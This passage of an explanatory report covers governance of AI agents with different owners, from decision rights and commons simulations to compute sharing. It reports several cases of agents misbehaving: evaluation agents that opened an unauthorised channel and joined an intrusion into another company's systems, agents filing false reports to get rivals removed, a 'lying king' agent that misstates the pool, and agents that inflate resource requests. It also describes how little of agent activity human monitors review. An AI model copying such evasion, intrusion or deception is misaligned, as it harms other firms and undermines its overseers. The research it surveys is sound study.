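# Many AI agents and developers without a common authority

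## What it means to have no common authority

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents increasingly edit the same code, trade on the same markets and send requests to the same servers. When these agents have different principals, there is often no common authority over them, meaning no body that can make decisions binding on every party and enforce them. Competing AI developers are in the same position. Each makes its own decisions, and some of those decisions harm others.

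A company that runs thousands of agents can settle a conflict between two of them by rewriting their instructions, but nobody can rewrite the instructions of both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Even a single owner still has to work out who proposes, approves and checks what its agents do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has to do this for about 30,000 agents, the number doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

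### The four steps of a decision

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out or check a given kind of decision. This four-part division comes from the economists Fama and Jensen, who wanted to explain in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) why large corporations survive even though their managers decide what to do with other people's money. Their four steps are initiation (proposing a use of resources), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the choice) and monitoring (measuring how the deciders performed and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control.

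On this account, the owner of a small firm can hold all four rights (to propose, approve, carry out and review a decision) because the owner also pays for the mistakes. In a large corporation, managers bear little of the gain or loss, so the organisations that last give management and control of a decision to different people. Executives propose a factory and build it, while the board approves the plan and reviews the results. In both cases, the person who decides either bears the consequences or answers to someone else. Much of the trouble with agents of different owners comes from decisions where the person or agent deciding does neither.

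*Owners vs executives and decisions vs control*, a management theory paper with no new data, objects that the scheme leaves "decision management" and "decision control" undefined. It also argues that nobody can control a decision, only the carrying out of a plan and its outcome. The first objection is a little unfair, since Fama and Jensen define both terms by listing the steps in each. The second is a fair point about the word "control", but it doesn't undermine the four steps, which are the useful part here.

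Approval can cover rules rather than individual actions. Institutions already delegate this way, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out, and the paper formalizes the idea for AI agents as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests. Roughly, the action must match what the principal meant (semantic), the evidence must support it (evidentiary), the agent must have followed the procedure (procedural) and the institution must permit it (institutional). The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

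Often nobody can be sure that an action passes all four tests, so a second version of the envelope admits an action *a* only if the probability that it passes is at least α(R(*a*)). R(*a*) measures the action's severity, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. A principal might accept 90% confidence for a calendar invitation but require 99.9% for a large payment.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes an agent's authority, which is how much it may decide, from its autonomy, which is how independently it works. An agent that reorders printer paper without asking anyone has a lot of autonomy but very little authority.

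Someone can have the formal right to approve a decision without having the power to make it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) takes up a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. If a manager signs off on one of three options that an agent chose and described, the manager keeps the formal right, but the agent has already made much of the decision.

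### Who ends up holding each step

AI developers are handing some of these steps to agents faster than others. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, track the handover of work execution, review, direction-setting and authorisation, which correspond closely to implementation, monitoring, initiation and ratification. The handover of execution has gone furthest. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November 2026. Review is following. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see about 0.0001% of the activity, or less. People still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions,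 such as whether to deploy a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating those too. Their forecast relies heavily on what the companies choose to publish about themselves.

Fama and Jensen's remedy is harder to apply in such a firm. The firm can separate duties by giving one agent the right to write code and another the right to review it, but if both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists this "model monoculture" among the conditions that let an error pass from agent to agent unnoticed.

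With two principals, the gap in oversight is between the organisations. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent an order with three fields: coffee, 03-07-2026, and a quantity of 18. The buyer's side means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's side reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each principal approved its own agent's mandate and each agent stayed within it, but nobody approved the combination. Nobody monitors the combination either, unless the two firms have built a way to do so, because each firm keeps its own logs. Once the supplier has accepted the order, the buyer cannot reverse it alone.

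Many agents inside one company can produce a similar gap if the people who start them share no budget. Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reports that the ride-hailing company Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months. Until recently, firms had encouraged staff to use as much AI as they could. Meta ran an internal leaderboard that gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend" (AI providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text). In effect, an employee at such a firm both proposes and approves the spending, the agent carries it out, and the company finds out from the bill. Sometimes the agents build other agents, which puts another step between the person who started the work and its cost.

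Uber responded by taking back part of the approval step. Lung (2026) reports in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* that each employee may now spend $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, can follow the total on a dashboard and must ask permission to spend more. Someone with two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month without asking. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by August Uber's AI costs had fallen while usage rose. Mills presents this as a case of companies finding cheaper ways to use AI, so the cap does not explain the whole drop in costs.

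Financial Express' *AI for everything until the hefty bill comes* describes how the security firm Palo Alto Networks, where more than 6,000 engineers use AI coding tools daily, budgets for whole teams under central rules. This leaves each team to decide who spends what. One of the firm's vice-presidents told the newspaper that quotas for individuals risk stifling innovation.

### Singular, federated and open governance

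Reid and colleagues sort these situations into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The tiers don't depend on the number or skill of the agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the software the agents run on and can intervene anywhere in the system. Coding agents on a private codebase are an example.

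Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. They agree on duties, disputes and liability, and they share infrastructure, such as a common message format or a system for identifying agents. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as an online marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within one international framework.

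In open environments, no one can assume shared rules. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow task and trust nobody, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second approach is called polycentric governance because several overlapping bodies make the rules and none is supreme.

The boundaries between tiers are easy to misjudge. A company that builds a customer-service agent may believe it is in the singular tier, but it no longer is once a customer uses their own agent to contact it. A single company can also contain several organisations, because Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team. Two departments with separate budgets and rival targets can therefore be in the federated tier even if they report to the same chief executive.

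A common authority can also exist and fail to govern. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had authority over every agent, including the right to approve such an action, but nobody there had approved this one.

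The three tiers rest on the premise that agents that are each safe and reliable can still form a system that is not. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, illustrates how errors spread with an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that had never existed and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they devoted all their efforts to recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

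This illustrates contagion well, but it does not quite prove the premise, because the first agent made a plain mistake on its own. It also comes from an experiment, and Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found that few organisations were yet deliberately connecting agents to one another. A better test of the premise would be a case in which every agent works exactly as its owner intends.

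### Ten deployers and one extra agent

Suppose ten companies run agents on a shared service, and each can add one more. The extra agent is worth 5 to its owner but causes costs of 12, say by slowing the service down. All ten companies share these costs equally, so each bears 1.2. If only one company adds an agent, it nets 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, and the other nine lose 1.2 each, or 10.8 in total. That 10.8 is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. The agent leaves the ten companies worse off by 7 overall (5 − 12 = −7), but its owner considers only its own gain of 3.8.

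| Companies that add an agent | Result for each of them | Result for each company that holds back | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −1.2 | −7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −4.8 | −28 |
| 5 | −1 | −6 | −35 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Once five or more companies run an extra agent, even those companies lose money, but they keep their agents running. Whatever the other nine do, a company that runs its agent gains 5 and adds 1.2 to its own costs, so it is 3.8 better off than if it had held back. If all ten are running agents and one company withdraws, its result falls from −7 to −10.8. All ten running their agents is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only equilibrium in this example, although every company would prefer that nobody ran the extra agent.

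Every agent here works properly, and every company judges its own interest correctly. In Fama and Jensen's terms, each company holds all four decision rights over its agent, as the owner of a small firm does. But it bears only a tenth of the cost and is accountable to nobody for the rest.

A charge of 10.8 per extra agent, equal to the loss that agent causes the other nine, removes the incentive to add one. The owner who netted 3.8 now nets 3.8 − 10.8 = −7, which equals the agent's net effect on the whole group. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax.

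Any charge above 3.8 would have stopped this particular agent, and the higher charge of 10.8 is needed only because agents differ in value. With a charge of 4, the owner of an agent worth 6 still nets 6 − 1.2 − 4 = 0.8 and runs it, although it costs the group 12. With a charge of 10.8, the owner would lose 6 by running it and would leave it off. A flat ban would also stop an agent worth 15, which should run because it produces more than it costs. With the 10.8 charge, its owner would still net 3 and run it.

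The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows the 5 and the 12. In practice, even the gain is hard to measure. Lung quotes Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, as saying of the company's own figures that it was very hard to link AI use to more useful features for customers. Somebody must also have the right to collect the charge, and among ten independent companies nobody does.

The companies could promise one another to hold back, but each would still gain 3.8 by breaking the promise. They could agree on fines, but the size of the fine needed depends on how often breaches are caught. If the group catches half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 7.6 to make a breach unprofitable on average. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 38. Someone also has to monitor for breaches, and each company would rather leave that to the other nine.

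If a single organisation owned all ten companies, it would weigh the 12 against the 5 and never start the agents. But central control is not always better. The knowledge needed for a good decision is often spread among many people who cannot easily pass it on, which is Fama and Jensen's reason for delegating in complex organisations. Whoever holds the authority can also abuse it or, as Törnberg notes, come to serve narrower interests. And a central authority's mistakes reach everyone at once, much as a flaw in an agent's specification, in Reid and colleagues' account, is repeated in every copy that an organisation runs.

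### Ways to coordinate

The ten companies lack an institution, meaning a set of rules about who may do what and a way to enforce them. The main mechanisms institutions use are old. Törnberg argues that the same population of agents can produce very different results under different institutions, but he leaves it to experiments to determine which rules work for agents.

- Hierarchy gives one superior body the right to approve and check what everyone below it does.
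- A cap is a fixed upper limit on what one party may take, request or submit, such as Uber's $1,500 a month.
- A price makes each party pay for what it uses or for the cost it puts on others, like the charge of 10.8.
- A sanction is a penalty that a group or authority imposes for breaking a rule, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can use sanctions, among other rules, to sustain cooperation.
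- Reputation lets parties choose whom to deal with by past conduct, so that cheating today costs business tomorrow.
- A contract commits the parties who sign it to stated duties and can settle in advance how they will resolve a dispute.
- A standard fixes a common way of doing something, for instance whether 03-07 means March or July.
- Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand.
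- Law binds parties whether or not they agreed to it, and courts and regulators enforce it.

Methods of coordination differ in how much authority they need. Hierarchy and law need a body that can already give orders. Contracts and liability rely on courts. A group can set caps, prices and sanctions for itself if it can also monitor its members. Standards and reputation can spread with nobody in charge, which makes them easy to start but also means that agents and developers can easily ignore them.

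Several of them also rely on facts about people that do not hold for agents. An employee who loses a job or a good name has to live with the loss, whereas an owner can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity. Törnberg concludes that reputation and sanctions are weaker when they target the agent, and that accountability has to rest on an identifiable person or organisation that operates it, backed by records of what the agent did and which model it ran on. Reid and colleagues also argue that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, and they want an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent. Fining the owner can still work if someone can show who owned the agent.

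## Agents harvesting a shared lake

The ten companies with their extra agents each made a single choice, and none could watch or respond to the others. Most shared resources are used over a longer period, and their users can talk, monitor each other and change their behavior. The usual example is a lake full of fish. It is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can draw on it and what one user takes is no longer available to the rest.

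In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated lake called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether AI agents can sustain a shared resource with nobody in charge. Other researchers have since added laws, votes, penalties and kings to it.

### How the lake works

Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps.

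1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one ton at a time to random agents that still want more, until none are left. This detail comes from *Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilt the fishery for simple learning programs.
3. Every agent sees what the others caught, and they discuss it in ordinary language.
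4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

A run lasts at most twelve months. The instructions explain the rules and push the agents neither towards greed nor towards restraint.

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they take 50 and leave 50, which grows back to 100 by the next month. They can do this indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons, they empty the lake in the third month.

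| Month | Tons at the start | Tons the agents want | Tons left | Tons after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The five agents end up with 160 tons, or 32 each. If each had harvested ten tons a month, each would have ended the year with 120.

Each agent decides its own catch and keeps all of it, while the whole group shares the loss from overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each. The next month starts with 80 tons. To get back to 100, the group must leave 50 in the lake, so it can catch 30 instead of 50. If the agents share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The greedy agent is 6 tons ahead (10 − 4), the other four have lost 16 between them, and the group is 10 tons worse off.

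Unlike the ten companies, the agents meet again every month, which changes the payoff from overfishing. If the group never repairs the damage and fishes the smaller lake at 8 tons each, the greedy agent loses 2 tons a month, which cancels its gain after five months. A selfish agent therefore has good reason to hold back as long as it expects the others to, but it should take as much as it can if it expects them to empty the lake.

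### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Each model had five runs per scenario, fifteen in all, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in eight runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main results never succeeded. Several of them averaged one month of survival and 20 tons per agent, which is what five agents get by emptying the lake in the first month.

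When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs, over-use rose by 22%. Negotiation made up 54% of what the agents wrote to one another, sharing information made up 45%, and excuses and rebukes made up the remaining 1%.

Many of the failures look like poor foresight. When a model had to pick a catch on its own, outside the game, it chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent caught 29 more tons.

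Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but the sentence also includes the sustainable amount, which the agents had trouble working out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeats the wording, including the amount. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the moral question and how much from giving the agents that number.

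*Kant-Q* uses a purer version of the idea. Its algorithm learns a single action for all five agents, so none can choose to take more than the others. This makes the lake easy to manage, and each agent catches 120 tons in twelve months.

The 2024 groups were also vulnerable to selfish newcomers. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the original members persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, but they had no way to fine or expel it.

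### What people do in the same position

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested a version of this problem with people in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). The title is a reply to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. People in groups of eight received tokens that they could put into a safe private investment or a shared pool. The pool's return started high but fell as the group put more in. The table gives the results when each person had 25 tokens a round.

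| What the group could do | Share of the best possible return from the pool | After subtracting the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Choose in silence | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine each other in silence | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines the group had chosen | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion did more harm than good because people spent so much on punishing each other, sometimes out of revenge. When groups discussed and chose their own fines, the fines worked very well, but only a handful of groups did this.

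These percentages can't be compared directly with GovSim's survival rates, because the laboratory pool started afresh each round and could not die out. The order of the results can still be compared. Talking helps both people and agents, but the original GovSim had no counterpart to the last two rows of the table.

### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the lake in which an agent can propose a law each month as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone. Before the vote, the software tests the law on a copy of the lake and shows the agents a summary of its effects. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically every month from then on, much as a blockchain can enforce rules among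 strangers.

In Rehm's setup, each agent also needs 7 tons a month, and one that falls short and has no savings left drops out permanently. A run succeeds if the group lasts twelve months without any agent starving this way, even if it has expelled members.

Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, each played five runs under every condition. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100 tons, groups succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) without lawmaking and 30 of 40 (75.0%) with it. If lawmaking made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3.5% of the time. Correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm ran raises that figure to 21%, so the result is encouraging but far from settled.

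Lawmaking made little difference when fish were scarce. In one version, the lake's capacity shrank to 65 tons, which left 32.5 tons a month for agents that needed 35, and 5% of groups succeeded whether or not they had laws. In the harshest version, it shrank to 56 tons, which left 28 tons a month. Only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, and none of the groups without laws did.

Agents did propose expelling members so that there would be fewer to feed. Laws that would expel a member named in the summary made up 16.9% of proposals, but 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Rehm then put different versions of an expulsion law from one of the runs to a vote. When the summary named the agent who would be expelled immediately, 8.3% of voters approved. When the same expulsion would happen only in a later round, and the summary therefore showed no effect yet, 54.7% approved.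 Most voters in the second group had understood the law, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal in their reasons.

In the harshest version, two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting, and all eleven groups that succeeded this way had expelled members. The other was giving the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five agents alive, because they voted to share the reserve. Allowing one agent to pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. That agent also passed fewer laws than a majority did, so the test is weak evidence about one-agent rule.

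### Penalties, and agents that abuse them

Rehm's laws are enforced automatically, so nobody has to spend anything to punish a rule-breaker, which removes a large part of the problem that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents played a game in which each could pay into a common fund. Agents that discussed their own rules settled on a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth. Under their rule, any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but nothing in the game deducted it. An outside program searching for good rules produced a blunter one, under which agents were to spend a token to punish anyone who gave less than 10.

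*Internal vs. External* concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions on their own members. Rehm's votes suggest a narrower conclusion, since his agents were willing to limit catches and mainly resisted expulsion.

Letting agents punish each other is not enough either. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play a commons game in which two groups of five drew on one pool. In a second version, a player could pay 1 token to make a member of its own group lose 2. On a scale from 0 (best for everyone) to 1 (purely selfish play), the option to punish moved the models about 0.05 toward selfish play. This may be partly because players could not punish the other group, which was draining the same pool.

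Agents can also use punishment to attack each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied a larger simulated lake with 4 to 20 agents, as well as a simulated social network and a contest between chatbots. Half of the agents were "bad": some had received extra training on insecure code or bad advice, unrelated to fishing, and others had instructions to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the target.

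On the social network and in the chatbot contest, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an agent on the social network gains from the removal of any rival, whereas an agent that overfishes the lake leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent wants the actual offender removed. Agents told to win at all costs still filed many false reports on the lake.

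Ye and Steinhardt addressed this by keeping a running score of each agent's reliability, rather than judging each report on its own, and by increasing the penalty for repeated misconduct, including false reporting. Across the three settings, their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the naive one while catching the same share of bad ones, though no single version performed best in every setting.

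### One agent with power over the pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) asked what happens when one agent has more power over the resource than the others and owes them nothing. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds and cannot talk to each other. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Each agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. An agent that takes $3 more gains $1 from the extra money it takes and loses $0.75 from the smaller remainder, for a net gain of $0.25, while the other three lose a total of $2.25.

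Borah compared four arrangements:

- Four equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, with the same $30 limit.
- A king chooses last and can take everything that is left.
- A lying king can also announce a false figure for the pool before the others choose.

Averaged over eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a lying king. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 survived all five runs among equals and all five with a boss, but none with a king. GPT-4o survived every run with an honest king and three out of five with a lying one.

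Pools collapsed quickly even when the models understood the game. One agent that is free to empty a pool can do so even if the other three are careful. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet its pools collapsed in the first round under a king. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, but its pools under a lying king lasted an average of 1.2 rounds.

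Borah took the design from an experiment that James Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with 280 people, in which a boss or king also pushed groups towards overuse. GPT-4o behaved most like the human kings, while smaller models took three to four times as much. The king in this game is not a useful common authority, because it makes no rules for the others and nobody checks it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it proposes, approves and carries out its own catch.

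Five of the six models in Borah's main results never lost the pool when playing as equals, even without talking. That is much better than the 2024 results on the lake, but only part of the improvement comes from newer models. Borah's payoff rewards each agent immediately for what stays in the pool, so taking more is less tempting than in GovSim, where fish left in the water earn nothing until the next month.

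### Hundreds of agents

Members of a fishing group of four or five can keep track of one another, which is harder for users of a large online service. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 anonymous agents that could not communicate. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a user who wanted either to help the group or to look after themselves. Each model then turned its strategies into code. In every round of the commons game, an agent took either a restrained share or twice as much, knowing only how many agents had taken the restrained share in the previous round.

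Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who occasionally compared their results with another user's and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone doing better. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of 4 achieved 91% of the best possible welfare in the commons game, on a scale where the worst possible outcome is 0, while groups of 64 achieved 15%. In the small groups, 56% of users had group-minded agents, compared with 19% in the large ones.

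The rules of the game explain much of the gap. An agent that switches to the larger share takes an extra 1/8 of the stock in a group of 4, which noticeably affects everyone, but only an extra 1/128 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, which then do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 almost always contains some selfish agents, which outperform their restrained neighbours even as the whole group declines.

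Nobody in this model could talk, punish, exclude or make laws, so it shows what happens to large groups without institutions, not what must happen to all large groups. Users also lost nothing by switching and cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of where the risks are, not as a forecast.

### Identical agents that reason alike

Agents with different owners may still run on the same model and reason alike. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the lake. The copies could not communicate and differed only in their labels, A0 to A4. A common way to coordinate without communicating is for each agent to predict what the others will do and respond to that. This worked badly in GovSim because each copy predicted that the others would harvest and took this as a reason to harvest first. Groups lasted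 63.3% of the twelve months on the lake, but only 32.2% on average across all three GovSim scenarios.

Similarity between agents causes problems whenever they have to do different things. Suppose two copies of an agent must pick different targets out of eight. If both choose at random with the same probabilities, they succeed at most 7/8 of the time, whatever those probabilities are. To clear all eight targets in four steps, they must succeed four times in a row, with two fewer targets each time. Their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

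Yuan and colleagues made use of the similarity between agents. In the method their paper is named after, each agent works out what the situation requires of the group, divides up the task and takes the part that belongs to its label, without predicting what the others will do. Since the copies reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same division. Groups lasted an average of 85.2% of the twelve months across the lake, the pasture and the river. (This is a share of months, whereas Piatti and colleagues' survival rate is a share of runs.) When Yuan and colleagues left out the part of the method that deals with roles, the agents divided up the whole lake instead of the half they could safely take, and the figure fell to 58.1%.

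The method suits agents that would cooperate if they knew how, but someone has to give all five the same way of reasoning. Once four of them follow it, the fifth agent's owner can gain by telling it to take a little extra, and the method does nothing to prevent this. The "if everyone" sentence in GovSim has the same weakness. Piatti and colleagues could put that sentence into every agent's memory because they controlled all the agents.

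### How the experiments compare with Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom also studied real fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of which local users had managed for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that the long-lasting systems tended to share. The agent experiments cover some of these principles more fully than others.

| Ostrom's principle | What the agent experiments test |
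|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. Piatti and colleagues add a newcomer that the group cannot refuse, and Rehm's agents can expel members. |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Indirectly. Rehm's agents write rules for lakes of different capacity, but nobody compares well-fitted with ill-fitted rules. |
| Those who live under the rules can help change them | Yes, in Rehm's votes. |
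| Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | Partly. Ye and Steinhardt's agents report one another, but catches are public at no cost. |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Yes, in Ye and Steinhardt's scoring of repeated misconduct. |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No. Agents can argue, but there is nobody to hear an appeal. |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | No. The researcher grants or withholds that right. |
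| For larger systems, several layers of organisation | No. Every group is a single layer. |

Rehm himself links his votes to the third principle. The evidence on the fifth is weaker than it may look in the table, because Ye and Steinhardt wrote the rules and penalties themselves, whereas Ostrom's fishers and farmers generally made their own.

Monitoring is the most serious gap. In GovSim, the software publishes every catch accurately, with no effort from the agents. Real users of a commons have to spend time or money to get that information, and each would prefer that someone else did. Borah's lying king shows how much can go wrong when information about the resource comes from an interested party, but agents in these studies never have to decide whether to spend resources on a better count. The last three principles concern a group's relations with the outside world, which a closed simulation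 of five agents doesn't include.

### Does a simulated lake say anything about deployed agents?

One objection is that the lake scenario is unlike the settings where agents are actually deployed. The agents know exactly how fast the stock grows, the group is very small, and the models' training data very likely included discussions of the tragedy of the commons. Piatti and colleagues concede that real resources have far more complicated dynamics, but reply that simple settings make it easier to see why cooperation fails, and that the models of the day struggled even with these.

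Small changes to the text can also change the results substantially. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules and only told the agents how they regarded one another. They compared wholly friendly and wholly hostile groups of three agents across four models and three kinds of relation, and the friendly group clearly managed the resource better in ten of the twelve comparisons. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral gave different results from not mentioning their relations. In Rehm's harshest scenario, a sentence about duty to the community led 91% of agents to vote for their own removal, compared with 2.5% for a sentence about self-interest.

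Because of this sensitivity, it is unwise to treat any survival rate as a fixed property of a model, let alone of AI agents in general. Comparisons that keep the wording constant and change one rule are less affected, as when Borah lifts the limit on the last agent's catch. The sensitivity also matters in deployment, because owners write their agents' instructions. An agent told to get aggressive results will probably fish differently from one told to maintain good relations.

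Kumar and colleagues provide better evidence that the games predict how models behave in other tasks. They put the same 41 models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that had cooperated well in the games produced more accurate, more complete and better-written reports, even after allowing for general ability. But the links they single out involve games about matching one another's effort and team production, not the commons game. The teammates also shared a goal, unlike agents that belong to rival owners.

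*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests language-model agents in a setting closer to real use, where they draw on a shared energy supply. It also calculates what a single planner could have achieved, to check that restraint was possible. Willis and colleagues point to a real case in which so many programs competed to download AI training data from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of the sites offline. Those programs were much simpler than the agents harvesting the lake, and they had not been given information about how much traffic a site could handle.

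## Dividing computing capacity without a shared budget

Unused computing time can't be saved for later, so agents that share a server have to settle how much each gets now. The simplest rule is to ask each agent what it needs and, if the requests add up to more than the capacity, to scale them all down by the same proportion.

Suppose four agents with different owners share 100 units, divided in proportion to their requests, and each needs 30. If all four ask for 30, the requests add up to 120 and each agent gets 25. If one asks for about 38.6 instead, its share is 38.6/128.6, or the full 30 units, and the other three drop to 23.3 each. An agent gives up nothing by asking for more, so the other three have the same reason to inflate their requests.

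Without a limit on requests, the game has no Nash equilibrium. The agents need 120 units between them, so whatever they ask for, at least one gets less than the 30 it needs and could get more by inflating its request further. With a limit, the only equilibrium is for all four to ask for the maximum, which again gives each of them 25.

Nobody is worse off in that case, but the requests no longer carry information. Suppose instead three agents need 30 units each and the fourth needs 10, which adds up to exactly 100. If the first three each ask for 60 to be safe, the fourth has to ask for 20 to get its 10. All four get what they need, but the operator sees requests for 200 units and may buy capacity that nobody will use.

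Agents can also overload a server without exaggerating their needs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on one server. Each requests a reasonable amount of capacity for its own users, but together they request more than the server has. The paper's term for this is "competitive resource overreach".

### Caps, and agents told to serve everyone

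A cap of 30 would prevent the request for 38.6, but it might also lead agents with smaller needs to raise their requests towards 30. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a test of this in Resource Commons, an experiment in the POLIS research programme. In each of 960 one-round episodes, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity under the proportional rule. Every agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks before making its request. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own principal's payoff, and others to maximise the system's total welfare.

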